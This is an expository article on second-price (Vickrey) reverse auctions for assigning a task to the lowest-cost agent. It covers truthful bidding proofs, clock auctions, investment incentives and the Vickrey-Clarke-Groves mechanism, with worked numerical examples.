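# Second-price auctions for assigning a task to the lowest-cost agent

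## The problem of finding the cheapest agent

A second-price auction is a sealed-bid auction in which the best losing bid sets the price. It is also called a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, the economist who proposed it in 1961. Accounts usually describe a sale, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The rule also works for a buyer who wants a task done and must choose among several agents. Each agent names a cost, the lowest bidder gets the task, and the buyer pays that agent the second-lowest cost named. An auction held by a buyer is called a procurement auction or reverse auction. The task may be a construction job, a delivery or relaying a message through a computer network, and an agent may be a person, a firm or a program.

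The buyer wants to give the task to the agent with the lowest cost, but only the agents know their costs, and an agent has a reason to misstate its cost when money depends on what it reports.

### The model

A buyer wants one indivisible task done and values its completion at V. Agent i's cost, cᵢ, is the lowest payment for which it would do the task. This cost covers labour, materials and any other paid work the agent would have to turn down. The agent's bid is the cost it declares, which may differ from cᵢ.

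Costs are private, meaning that each agent knows its own cost and would not revise it after learning what the others know. For auctions that sell something, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where one bidder's willingness to pay does not affect another's. The assumption would not fit drilling through unexplored rock well, because one contractor's survey could change another's estimate.

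An agent that does the task for a payment r has utility r − cᵢ, an agent that does nothing and receives nothing has utility zero, and the buyer has utility V − r. Economists call such utilities quasi-linear because money is simply added to or subtracted from everything else. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, define the participants' utilities this way and also assume that everyone is risk neutral, so that a gamble is worth its average payoff. As Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, money makes it possible to measure how much an agent prefers one outcome to another.

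Adding up the gains of the buyer and the agent that does the task gives

(V − r) + (r − cᵢ) = V − cᵢ.

The payment determines how the two sides divide the gain but does not affect its size, provided that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Social efficiency, the largest possible sum of everyone's gains, therefore depends only on who does the work. The task should go to the agent with the lowest cost if that cost is below V, and to nobody otherwise.

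Suppose that V is 100 and that three agents, A, B and C, have costs of 40, 55 and 70.

| Who does the task | Cost | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 30 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a task is worth 100 to the buyer and would cost agent A 40, less than it would cost any other agent. A should do the task. If the buyer pays A 45, the buyer gains 55 and A gains 5; if the buyer pays 90, the buyer gains 10 and A gains 50. Their total gain is 60 either way. If the task were worth only 35 to the buyer, it would be efficient to leave it undone.

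Efficiency in this sense is different from paying as little as possible. Shoham and Grenager (2002), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with a message that must cross a network whose links belong to different companies. The route with the lowest total cost to the companies may not be the one on which the sender pays least. A public body may care mainly about efficiency, but a private buyer will usually care a good deal about how much it pays.

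### Why the simple methods fail

The most obvious method, picking an agent and reimbursing the cost it declares, rewards the agent for overstating its cost. If the buyer picks A, whose cost is 40, and A knows that the task is worth 100 to the buyer, A can declare 99 and make a profit of 59.

Demanding receipts helps only in part, because an agent can also inflate what it spends. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, model a monopoly that pads its costs to increase its reimbursement. Padding is pure waste in their model, but the regulator's best scheme allows some of it, because eliminating it would mean leaving more profit to low-cost firms. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, drawing on private construction, find that contracts that reimburse costs still do better than fixed-price contracts when a project is complex, because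 writing a complete design and renegotiating are both expensive. The auctions discussed here suit tasks that the buyer can describe fully in advance.

A second method is to post a fixed price and give the task to any agent that accepts. At a price of 30, no agent accepts, and a possible gain of 60 is lost. At 60, A and B both accept, and if the buyer chooses between them at random, the total gain averages 52.5. At 80, all three agents accept, and a random choice gives an average gain of 45. Asking the accepting agents for their costs does not help the buyer choose, because when the payment is fixed and the lowest declared cost wins, each agent does best to declare a cost close to zero. Nisan describes the equivalent problem in a sale, where giving an object away to whoever claims to value it most encourages everyone to exaggerate.

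Any price between 40 and 55 would have attracted A alone, but to choose such a price, the buyer would already have to know most of what it was trying to find out. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) examined the same problem for a whole market. The economist A. P. Lerner had suggested that a state agency might correct imperfect competition by trading at the price that full competition would produce. Vickrey objected that the agency would have to learn this price largely from the reports and actions of buyers and sellers, who would distort both in the hope of moving the price.

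The third method is to have the agents compete in a first-price auction. They submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidder gets the task and is paid its own bid. The buyer can set a reserve price and reject any bid above it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), companies and other organisations commonly buy goods and services this way.

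Competition limits how much agents exaggerate their costs, but it doesn't stop them from exaggerating. If A bids its true cost of 40, it wins and gains nothing, so A will add a margin. A larger margin increases A's profit if it wins but makes winning less likely. The right margin depends on what B and C will bid, which depends on what they expect A to bid. If A knew that B would bid 60 and C would bid more, A would bid 59, but it has to guess. If A expects its rivals to have high costs and bids 65 while B bids 60, B gets the task and the total gain falls from 60 to 45.

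A first-price auction can select the wrong agent even when no bidder makes a mistake. If the agents differ only in their particular costs and all bid as theory prescribes, the lowest-cost agent still wins. Vickrey showed that this can fail when the bidders are known to differ in other ways, for instance when one usually has lower costs than the other. Two such agents add different margins to the same cost, so the one with the higher cost may submit the lower bid. Vickrey also considered the expense of working out what to bid. A first-price bidder has to study the whole market as well as its own costs, and the chance of a wrong assignment grows if some bidders do this less thoroughly than others.

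### Four goals for a better procedure

A set of rules that turns declarations into an assignment and payments is called a mechanism. Porter and colleagues state four goals for one.

The first goal is truthfulness. Declaring its true cost should be a dominant strategy for each agent, meaning that it does at least as well as any other declaration, whatever the other agents declare. This is a strong requirement, but it lets an agent bid well without having to guess anything about its rivals. The second goal is individual rationality, which means that an honest agent should never end up worse off than if it had stayed away. The third is that the buyer should not pay more than the task is worth when the agents are honest. The fourth is efficiency, which means that with honest agents the task should go where the total gain is largest.

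The failed methods miss different goals. A posted price of 60 with a coin toss between the agents that accept is truthful, since an agent has no reason to accept a price below its cost or refuse one above it. No participant loses money, but part of the gain is wasted whenever the toss selects B. A first-price auction with a reserve price of 100 protects the buyer from a loss, and an agent that bids its true cost breaks even. However, the auction is not truthful, so it does not guarantee efficiency.

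The buyer could haggle or hold several rounds of offers, but the revelation principle shows that any outcome these procedures achieve in dominant strategies can also be achieved by asking agents to declare their costs. If every agent has a dominant strategy in some procedure, the buyer can instead ask for true costs and carry out each agent's dominant strategy on its behalf. The outcome is the same, and honesty is now a dominant strategy.

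Payments do much to make truthfulness possible. Nisan contrasts the problem with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns collective choices made without payments. The theorem shows that if there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may rank them in any order, any rule that can reach every outcome and that no participant can manipulate must always follow the wishes of a single participant. Payments can avoid this limit because they can make an agent bear the consequences of what it declares.

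Porter and colleagues prove that, even with payments, no mechanism can guarantee all four goals when there are two or more tasks and the buyer's value depends on which combination gets done. Suppose the buyer needs two tasks done, and the only two agents available can each do a different one. Each agent can demand nearly the whole value, so the buyer may have to pay almost twice what the tasks are worth to it. This conflict does not arise with a single task.

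### Where the idea came from

Vickrey's proposal was about contracts from the start. The third section of his 1961 article moves from auctions proper to a case he considered more important, awarding contracts by competitive sealed bids. His examples include construction contracts and the underwriting of securities. The usual practice was to accept the best bid on its own terms. Vickrey proposed to keep the sealed bids and the choice of winner, but set the price by the second-best bid. A bidder could then consider its own costs without having to study its rivals. Vickrey mostly described the argument in terms of a sale, and noted that for purchases the lowest bids take the place of the highest.

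Milgrom (2020), in *Auction Research Evolving*, dates the start of modern auction theory to this article and a companion piece of 1962. Vickrey shared the 1996 Nobel prize in economics with James Mirrlees for work on incentives when some people know more than others. He died three days after the announcement (*William Vickrey*, Nobel Prize website).

Computer scientists later took up the procurement version, because networks and software systems also have to divide work among parties with their own interests. Porter and colleagues state the single-task case exactly, as a second-price auction with V as the reserve price. They use this case, in which no agent fails, to show what the standard theory already covers before turning to their main subject, agents that may try to do a task and fail.

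### What theory, experiments and market data can establish

Under the second-price rule, honesty is provably an agent's best policy whenever the theorem's assumptions hold. The proof does not establish whether real costs are private or whether real bidders will recognise their best policy. Milgrom, who has proved theorems about auctions and designed large ones, points out that the most celebrated results in economics rest on deeply unrealistic assumptions. Milgrom defends such assumptions because they show how incentives work, but warns that a design taken from a theorem must be adapted to the setting where people will use it.

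Laboratory experiments can test behaviour directly, because the experimenter assigns each subject a cost or a value and can then compare it with the subject's bid. This control also makes experiments somewhat artificial. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, caution that real auctions involve much higher stakes and more varied bidders than experiments, whose subjects are typically students.

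In real markets the stakes are genuine, but researchers see only the bids, not the costs behind them. Economists often assume that bidders follow the theory and work backwards from the bids to the costs, a method called structural estimation. The results can help predict the effects of a rule change, but they cannot show that the bidders followed the theory. This reasoning is especially circular in a second-price auction, where an analyst who treats each bid as the agent's true cost has already assumed that agents bid honestly.

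Bajari and Hortacsu tested the method for first-price auctions on bids from a laboratory experiment. They estimated the bidders' values as if these were unknown, then compared the estimates with the values the experimenters had assigned. Of the four models they tried, the standard one with risk-neutral bidders came quite close once they allowed for differences between bidders. This result gives some support to first-price field studies, but it comes from one experiment and does not test second-price bidding.

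Researchers can occasionally estimate after an auction what the winner earned. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes work by the economist Robert H. Porter that did this for offshore drilling leases, using the oil later extracted, its price and the industry's costs. A buyer of tasks can seldom estimate the winner's cost as well. The winner's accounts may show what it spent, but they don't show the value of the other work it gave up, which is also part of the cost that matters for its bid.

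## The second-price rule and why honesty is the best bid

### The rule

A second-price auction for one task works as follows.

1. The buyer fixes a reserve price before opening any bids. In the basic version this price is V, the value of the task to the buyer, although a buyer that wants to pay less may prefer a lower one.
2. Each agent submits one sealed bid.
3. The lowest bidder gets the task if its bid is below V. If no bid is below V, nobody does the task and the buyer pays nothing.
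4. The buyer pays the winner the second-lowest bid or V, whichever is lower. A sole bidder receives V. Agents that do not get the task receive nothing.

Two agents may tie for the lowest bid. Vickrey broke ties with a random draw, while Porter and colleagues number the agents in advance and favour the lower number. Either method works, because in a tie the second-lowest bid equals the winner's own. If that bid was honest, the payment just covers the winner's cost, leaving the winner no better off than the loser.

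If agents A, B and C again have costs of 40, 55 and 70 and all bid honestly, the outcome depends on V.

| V | Who does the task | Payment | A's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 55 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| 50 | A | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When V is 100, B's bid sets the price. When V is 50, B's bid of 55 exceeds the reserve price, so A receives the reserve price and the buyer breaks even. When V is 30, even A's cost is more than the task is worth, so leaving it undone is efficient.

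In the first row, the buyer pays A 55, although A would have accepted 40. Paying A its own bid instead would not save the buyer the difference, because A would then bid more than 40. *Lecture 8* (Mądry, Dudeanu and Giurgiu, 2012), a set of course notes, derives the second-price rule by considering how people would bid in a first-price auction if they all knew each other's valuations. In the procurement version, A would bid just under 55, the highest bid that still beats B. The second-price rule pays A almost the same amount, but A doesn't need to know anything about B.

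### The proof

Take one agent with cost c and bid b. Let m be the lower of V and the lowest bid among the agent's rivals. If b is below m, the agent gets the task and receives m. If b is above m, it gets neither the task nor any money. Its gain is therefore

m − c if b < m,

0 if b > m.

The agent's own bid does not affect m, so the agent in effect faces a fixed price that it cannot see. Bidding b means accepting any price above b. An agent with cost c should accept every price above c and refuse every price below c, so it should bid exactly c.

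The same argument can be set out by cases, comparing each kind of dishonest bid with an honest one.

| Bid | Position of m | Gain from this bid | Gain from bidding c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated (b above c) | Below c | 0 | 0 |
| Overstated (b above c) | Between c and b | 0 | m − c, a profit |
| Overstated (b above c) | Above b | m − c | m − c |
| Understated (b below c) | Below b | 0 | 0 |
| Understated (b below c) | Between b and c | m − c, a loss | 0 |
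| Understated (b below c) | Above c | m − c | m − c |

The honest bid does at least as well in every row, and this remains true when bids tie. If b equals m, the agent gets either m − c or zero, depending on how the buyer breaks the tie, and an honest bid always earns the larger of the two.

Suppose that V is 100 and A overstates its cost by bidding 60, while B and C bid honestly. B gets the task, and A gives up the 15 it would have earned. The total gain falls from 60 to 45. Suppose instead that A and B bid honestly and C understates its cost by bidding 35. C gets the task and receives 40, the amount of A's bid, but the work costs C 70, so C loses 30. The buyer pays less than it would have paid A, but the total gain falls from 60 to 30.

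The proof takes m as given. This is reasonable if the buyer has set the reserve price in advance and the rivals have sealed their bids, because neither can then respond to the agent's bid. It would not be reasonable if the agents had agreed on their bids beforehand, so Vickrey stated the result for bidders who do not collude.

A small misstatement reduces an agent's profit very little on average. Suppose A thinks m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. An honest bid of 40 then earns A 18 on average. A bid of 50 does worse only when m falls between 40 and 50. This happens one time in ten and loses A 5 on average, so the expected loss is 0.5. A bid of 60 has an expected loss of 2. Doubling the overstatement quadruples the loss, but both losses are small compared with 18. An agent that learned to bid only by watching its profits might therefore take a long time to find the best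 bid. Whether people bid honestly in practice is a question for experiments.

### Why honesty is only weakly dominant

Economists, including Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci (2026) in *Investments in First-Price and Second-Price Procurement Auctions*, call honest bidding a weakly dominant strategy in this auction. An honest bid never does worse than a dishonest one, and for any dishonest bid there are values of m at which the honest bid does better. Often the two do equally well. If B bids 55, for example, A earns 15 from any bid below 55. Mądry and colleagues prove the result by comparing the same cases, but they describe honesty as strictly dominant. That is too strong, because a strictly dominant bid does better than every alternative against every possible set of rival bids.

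A dishonest bid often leaves the bidder no worse off, so the auction has some odd equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant could gain by changing only its own. Suppose V is 100, C bids 0, and A and B both bid 150. C gets the task despite having the highest cost, receives the reserve price of 100 and gains 30. A could take the task only by bidding below 0, and it would then receive 0 for work that costs it 40. A has no reason to change its bid, and neither does B.

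This equilibrium depends on A and B submitting bids that can never earn them more than honest bids and might earn them less. If C had bid 60 instead of 0, A would have earned nothing by bidding 150, but 20 by bidding honestly. The usual prediction that everyone bids honestly therefore assumes not only equilibrium but also that agents avoid any bid if another bid never does worse and sometimes does better.

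### What else honest bidding achieves

When every agent bids its cost, the lowest bidder is the lowest-cost agent, and the buyer awards the task only if that cost is below V. This outcome is efficient even if some agents usually have lower costs than others. In a first-price auction, such differences can cause the task to go to an agent that doesn't have the lowest cost.

An honest agent cannot lose money, because it gets the task only if m is at least its cost, and it then receives m. The buyer cannot lose money either, even if agents are dishonest, because it never pays more than V for a task worth V. Porter and colleagues prove the same for a broader mechanism that includes this auction as a special case. The second-price auction therefore meets all four of their goals.

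An agent also does not need any beliefs about its rivals. The comparison between honest and dishonest bids holds separately for each value of m, so it does not matter how likely the agent thinks each value is, how many rivals there are, what they know or whether they bid sensibly. Porter and colleagues contrast this with mechanisms in which honesty is best only for an agent that has the right beliefs about the others.

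Vickrey expected this simplicity to save bidders mental effort and some expense. Bidders would keep most of the saving at first, but it might also attract more of them. More bidders would give a buyer of tasks a better chance of finding an agent with a very low cost, and a lower price.

An agent's attitude to risk does not affect its best bid in a second-price auction either. It does in a first-price auction, because adding a margin is a gamble. Suppose A, with its cost of 40, faces one rival whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 100. If A cares only about its average profit, it should bid 70, which wins half the time and makes a profit of 30 when it wins. If A is cautious and its satisfaction rises with the square root of its profit, so that each further unit of money matters less to it, it should bid 60, accepting a smaller profit to win two times in three. In a second-price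 auction, A should bid 40 in both cases. Whatever m turns out to be, no other bid would have earned A more money, so 40 is its best bid as long as it prefers more money to less.

### Why not the third price?

Vickrey considered and rejected a third-price rule for sales, the counterpart of paying the third-lowest bid when assigning a task. The second-price rule already gives the object to the bidder who values it most, so a third-price rule could not improve the assignment, and it would again give bidders a reason to misstate their values.

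In procurement, a third-price rule would lead agents to understate their costs. Suppose V is 100, and A and C honestly bid 40 and 70. B's cost is 55, so an honest bid would lose. If B bids 39 instead, it gets the task and receives the third-lowest bid, which is 70. B gains 15 by lying, but the total gain falls from 60 to 45 because the task no longer goes to A, the lowest-cost agent.

The lie is also risky. If C had bid 50, B would have received 50 for work that costs it 55. B must weigh the chance of winning at a loss against the chance that one rival bids below B's cost and the other well above it. How far B should understate its cost depends on the other bidders, who face the same calculation about B. Agents would again have to study their rivals, which the second-price rule makes unnecessary.

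The third-price rule fails because an agent's payment differs from the bid it must beat. B must bid below 40 to win, but the buyer then pays it 70. If the buyer always gives the task to the lowest bidder below V and pays the losers nothing, the same comparison shows that only the second-price rule makes honesty the best bid.

Suppose an agent wins with any bid below m. For honesty to be its best policy, every winning bid must bring the same payment, p, because otherwise the agent would choose the winning bid that pays most. If p were higher than m, an agent with a cost between m and p would lose the auction by bidding honestly but could profit by understating its cost. If p were lower than m, an agent with a cost between p and m would win by bidding honestly but lose money, so it would do better to overstate its cost and stay out. Honesty is therefore the best policy only if the payment equals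 m. It is not the best policy in a first-price auction, because each winning bid brings a different payment.

### The descending-clock auction

Vickrey arrived at the second-price rule by looking for a sealed-bid procedure that would give the same result as the ordinary open auction, in which bidders raise the price until only one is left.

The open auction for a task is the descending-clock auction. The buyer starts the price at V and lowers it steadily, and agents drop out when they no longer want the task at the current price. The last agent left does the task at the price where its final rival dropped out. If V is 100 and the agents follow their interests, C leaves at 70 and B at 55. A then does the task for 55, as in the sealed auction. If V is 50, only A takes part, so the clock stops at once and A receives 50. If V is 30, nobody takes part.

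An agent should stay in until the price falls to its cost. Leaving earlier risks missing a profitable job, and staying longer risks winning an unprofitable one. The earlier proof applies almost word for word if m stands for the price at which the agent's last rival leaves. The agent cannot change this price by planning to leave earlier or later, because until it leaves, its rivals see only that it is still in. A sealed bid in a second-price auction amounts to telling a representative in advance when to drop out.

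Agents in an open auction can see when their rivals leave, while agents submitting sealed bids cannot. This information doesn't help them when costs are private. But if one contractor's early exit suggested that the ground was harder to drill than the others had thought, the two auctions could give different results. The match also depends on the price moving smoothly, as Vickrey assumed, because an auction whose price falls straight from 60 to 50 cannot end at 55.

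The buyer learns less from a clock auction than from a sealed one. After a sealed auction it knows that A bid 40, but after a clock auction it knows only that A was willing to work for 55.

The name can cause confusion, because the Dutch auction, used to sell flowers, also has a falling price. In a Dutch auction the first bidder to accept the price wins and pays it, so bidders face the same decision as in a first-price auction. A buyer of tasks would instead start with a low price and raise it until an agent accepted. Vickrey pointed out that a small change to the machinery would turn a Dutch auction into a second-price one. The first bidder to press a button would win, but the clock would keep running, with no visible sign that anyone had pressed, until a second bidder pressed and set the price. In the procurement version, the price would rise from zero, A would press at 40 and B at 55,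 and A would get the task for 55.

### Incentives to cut costs

So far we have taken the agents' costs as fixed, but an agent can often lower its cost before the auction by buying better equipment or training its staff. The second-price rule rewards such spending by the right amount.

Suppose V is 100 and A cuts its cost from 40 to 30. It still receives 55, so its gain rises by 10, from 15 to 25. The total gain also rises by 10, from 60 to 70. If instead A's cost stays at 40 and B cuts its cost from 55 to 35, B gets the task, receives 40 and gains 5. The total gain also rises by 5, from 60 to 65, because the buyer saves 15 by paying 40 instead of 55, but A loses its profit of 15. If instead C cut its cost from 70 to 45, A would still do the task at a cost of 40, so C would gain nothing and the total gain would stay at 60. The buyer would pay A 45 instead of 55, which would only move 10 from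 A to the buyer.

This holds in general. Without a given agent, the largest total gain available would be V − m. With that agent, and with everyone bidding honestly, the total gain W is

W = (V − m) + max(m − c, 0).

The last term is the agent's own profit. Since the agent's cost has no effect on V − m, any change in its cost changes its profit and the total gain by the same amount. B would therefore spend up to 5 to lower its cost to 35, which is the saving's total value to everyone. If the agents are unsure of one another's costs when they invest, the two changes are still equal on average.

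Economists had studied a wider version of this question as part of the hold-up problem, in which someone who has already spent money on a project risks losing the benefit in later bargaining. Rogerson (1992), in *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem*, showed that when agents first invest and then have to agree on a joint action, fully efficient solutions exist under several different assumptions about who knows what. Tomoeda (2018), in *Efficient Investments in the Implementation Problem*, takes this to mean that a broad class of efficient mechanisms, including the second-price auction, has an equilibrium with efficient investment. Tomoeda also cites a converse result from Hatfield and colleagues (2018), that an efficient mechanism can guarantee such an equilibrium, whatever the agents' investment opportunities, only if honesty is a dominant strategy.

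But there may also be inefficient equilibria. Suppose A can spend 10 to cut its cost from 40 to 20, and B can spend 12 to cut its cost from 55 to 25. V is still 100.

| Who invests | Lowest cost | Spending | Total gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| A only | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| B only | 25 | 12 | 63 |
| Both | 20 | 22 | 58 |

The best outcome is for A alone to invest, and this is an equilibrium. But if A expects B to invest, A will not, because it would be paid only 25 while the investment costs 10 and the work costs 20. If B expects A not to invest, B will invest, because it is paid 40 and makes 3 after all its expenses. B investing alone is also an equilibrium, although the total gain is 7 lower than if A alone had invested.

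Tomoeda shows that when agents can invest only before the mechanism runs, no efficient rule can always prevent such outcomes. In Tomoeda's model, the problem disappears if agents can also invest afterwards at the same cost and benefit from delaying the expense. In the example, A could then bid 30, the 10 it would invest plus the 20 the work would cost, and B could bid 37. A would win, receive 37 and invest only after getting the contract. If B invested early, it would still face A's bid of 30 and lose 7 overall. This remedy suits a contractor that can buy a machine after signing, but not one that needs years of research before it can bid.

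The buyer may not like the result of a second-price auction even when it leads to efficient investment. King, Welling and McAfee (1992), in *Investment decisions under first and second price auctions*, model two identical bidders who invest without seeing each other's choices. They describe a sale but apply the result to government contracts. In a second-price auction, one bidder invests the efficient amount and wins, while the other invests nothing. In a first-price auction, both choose their investments at random, so some spending is wasted.

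For example, suppose a buyer values a task at 100, two agents each start with a cost of 100, and an agent can cut its cost by x by spending x²/120. The efficient choice is for one agent to spend 30 to cut its cost to 40. In a second-price auction, that agent is paid 100 because its rival's cost is still 100. It keeps the net gain of 30, and the buyer gains nothing. In a first-price auction, the net gain averages only 20, but competition between the agents gives all of it to the buyer. The buyer would therefore choose the first-price auction, even though it wastes a third of the possible gain.

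The comparison changes when rivals can see an investment. Arozamena and Cantillon (2004), in *Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions*, find that firms tend to invest less in cutting costs before a first-price auction than before a second-price one, and that this underinvestment is socially inefficient. They invest less because they expect rivals to compete harder in response. If A visibly lowers its cost in a first-price auction, B bids lower, and A loses part of the benefit. In a second-price auction, B bids its own cost whatever A has done.

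Ceesay and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on how the investment changes the likelihood of each possible cost. They model two agents whose costs may be low, medium or high, and let one of them invest. In one case, the investment makes a low cost more likely and a medium cost less likely, but leaves the chance of a high cost unchanged. A rival with a medium cost is unlikely to beat an investor with a low cost, so its bid matters mainly when the investor's cost is medium or high. In that event, the investor is more likely than before to have a high cost. The rival therefore bids higher, which helps the investor. Arozamena and Cantillon's assumptions exclude investments of this kind.

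A first-price auction can also give the stronger incentive to invest when the rival does bid lower, because a low-cost agent sometimes earns more in it than in a second-price auction. In some of the cases that Ceesay and colleagues describe, the buyer prefers the first-price auction only because it leads an agent to make an investment that the agent would not make in a second-price auction. Such an investment costs more than it would add to the total gain if the task always went to the lowest-cost agent. The buyer benefits because it pays less for the task and the agent pays for the investment.

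## The rule as a special case of the generalised Vickrey auction

In a second-price auction, an agent's bid affects whether it gets the task but not how much it then receives. The generalised Vickrey auction (GVA) extends this idea to several tasks, several goods, or any decision that affects a group. Economists also call it the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, because Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves arrived at related rules in the early 1970s.

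### The general rule

MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994), in *Generalized Vickrey Auctions*, describe the GVA in three steps.

1. Each participant declares how much every possible outcome is worth to it. If an outcome requires the participant to work, its value is minus the cost of that work.
2. The organiser, meaning whoever runs the auction, chooses the outcome with the largest declared total.
3. Each participant receives the others' declared total at that outcome, minus the largest total the others could have reached without it. If the result is negative, the participant pays that amount.

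Write rⱼ(x) for the value that participant j declares for outcome x, and x* for the chosen outcome. Participant i receives

pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*) − Gᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the others' best total without i.

The GVA is easy to confuse with the generalised second-price auction. Varian and Harris (2014) point out in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that the latter is a different design, which search engines use to sell advertisements. In that auction, an advertiser's price depends on the next bid below its own, and honest bidding is not a dominant strategy.

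### The general proof

Let vᵢ(x) be participant i's true value for outcome x. Its gain from taking part is

vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*) − Gᵢ.

Participant i cannot affect Gᵢ, which depends only on what the others declare, so it wants the organiser to choose the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms. The organiser chooses the outcome that maximises rᵢ(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x). If i declares its true values, these two sums are the same, and the organiser picks the outcome that is best for i. A false declaration cannot lead to a better outcome for i.

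The argument holds whatever the others declare, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If everyone is honest, the declared total equals the true total and the outcome is efficient.

An honest participant's gain equals the highest total value with it minus the highest total value without it. This gain cannot be negative if every outcome that was possible without the participant is still possible when it joins, and costs it nothing. *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Narahari, 2012) states these conditions for individual rationality. A task auction meets them because the buyer can always ignore a new agent's bid.

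### Deriving the second price

To apply the GVA to a single task, we also have to count the buyer's interests. Porter and colleagues describe doing this by adding a dummy participant whose values are the buyer's. Suppose for now that everyone knows the task is worth V to the buyer, and that the buyer pays whatever the agents are due.

If V = 100 and the three agents have costs of 40, 55 and 70, as before, the largest total is 100 − 40 = 60, which is reached when A does the task.

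| Agent | Others' total at the chosen outcome | Others' best total without the agent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 − 55 = 45 | 55 |
| B | 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 | 0 |

The first row leaves out A's own cost because the calculation counts only the others' values and costs. The buyer gets a task worth 100, and B and C do nothing, so the total is 100. Without A, B would do the task and the total would be 45. The difference is 55, which is B's bid.

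More generally, let s be the second-lowest bid. If the lowest bid is below V, the winner receives

V − max(V − s, 0),

which is the lower of V and s. The reserve price thus comes from the same formula as the second price. The zero covers the case in which nobody else could do the task for less than it is worth.

The payment of 55 equals A's contribution to everyone else, because without A, B would have to do the task at a cost of 55. Once the buyer has paid A, the other participants together gain 45, the same as they would have without A, and A keeps the remaining 15. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the general principle as charging each person the cost that their choice imposes on others, or paying them the benefit it brings. The winner of a sale imposes a cost because the runner-up goes without the object, whereas the winner in procurement confers a benefit by saving the runner-up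 the work.

### The problems Clarke and Groves were solving

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, studied goods that everyone shares, such as street lighting. If people pay in proportion to the benefit they report, each has a reason to report less and let the others pay. Clarke proposed to assign everyone a share of the cost in advance, ask what they demand, and then adjust each person's payment for the effect of their declaration on the others.

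Clarke's scheme allows the amount of the good to vary, but a yes-or-no decision shows the idea. Suppose a lamp costs 90 and three residents are each assigned 30 of the cost. They value the lamp at 70, 20 and 10, so building it is efficient. After paying their shares, the first resident would gain 40 and the other two would lose 10 and 20. Without the first resident's declaration, the lamp would not be built, so that resident pays an extra 30, the combined loss of the other two, and still gains 10.

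The residents together pay 120 for a lamp that costs 90. Clarke recognised that contributions would generally exceed the cost and that participants might make side deals to avoid the excess, but expected it to be tiny in large groups. With more than ten people and a typical gap of 10 per cent between the prices assigned to them and those their neighbours' demands implied, the excess would be at most 0.05 per cent of the cost. That estimate depends on simplifying assumptions about how demand responds to price and does not apply to a yes-or-no decision like the one about the lamp.

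Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a company whose head divides resources among largely independent divisions. The head must rely on reports from the division managers, who may exaggerate to get more. Under Groves's scheme, each manager receives their own division's actual profit plus the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make based on the reports, minus a constant. Ordinary profit sharing would also give managers a reason to be honest, but each would then earn less when another manager made a bad decision. Under Groves's scheme, a manager's pay depends on what the others report but not on how well they carry out their decisions.

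Groves proved that honest reporting was an equilibrium in this setting. Holmström (1979) recounts in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* that Groves and Martin Loeb later showed honest reporting was a dominant strategy when participants could fully communicate their preferences.

Any amount that does not depend on the participant's own report can replace Groves's constant, and the proof of truthfulness still works. The choice greatly affects how much the buyer pays. With no deduction, A would receive 100 and B and C would receive 60 each, a total of 220 for a task worth 100. The GVA subtracts from each agent's payment what the others could have achieved without that agent, which reduces the payments to 55, zero and zero.

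The deduction must apply whether or not the participant wins. Narahari mistakenly classes as a Groves mechanism a sale in which the winner pays twice the lowest of the other bids and the losers pay nothing. If the participants value the item at 20, 15 and 12 and all bid honestly, the winner pays 24 and loses 4, but could avoid the loss by bidding zero.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose a buyer needs two deliveries made on the same morning, and two agents, A and B, can make them. A has only one van and would have to hire another to make both, so its cost for the pair is higher than the sum of its costs for each delivery alone.

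| | Task 1 only | Task 2 only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| B's cost | 15 | 14 | 29 |

If the buyer holds two separate second-price auctions and the agents bid their costs for each task alone, A wins both. It receives 15 for task 1 and 14 for task 2, 29 in all, but doing both tasks costs it 30. The cheapest arrangement is for A to do task 1 and B to do task 2, at a total cost of 24. Giving both tasks to B would cost 29, and giving task 1 to B and task 2 to A would cost 27.

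In the GVA, each agent reports all three costs, and the mechanism chooses the cheapest arrangement. Both tasks always get done, so the buyer's value cancels out of the payments, which depend only on costs. Each agent receives the lowest cost at which the others could do both tasks without it, minus the others' cost in the chosen arrangement. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) also use this formula in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*.

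- Without A, B would do both tasks for 29. With A, B does only task 2, for 14. A receives 29 − 14 = 15.
- Without B, A would do both tasks for 30. With B, A does only task 1, for 10. B receives 30 − 10 = 20.

A gains 5 and B gains 6. B's payment for task 2 is well above A's bid of 12 for that task alone, because A is already doing task 1 and adding task 2 would cost it another 20.

Neither agent can do better by lying. If A declared a cost of 20 for the pair, it would get both tasks and receive 29, losing 1 instead of gaining 5. If A declared 14 instead of 10 for task 1, the cheapest arrangement would appear to be B doing task 1 and A doing task 2. A would then receive 14 for work costing 12, gaining only 2.

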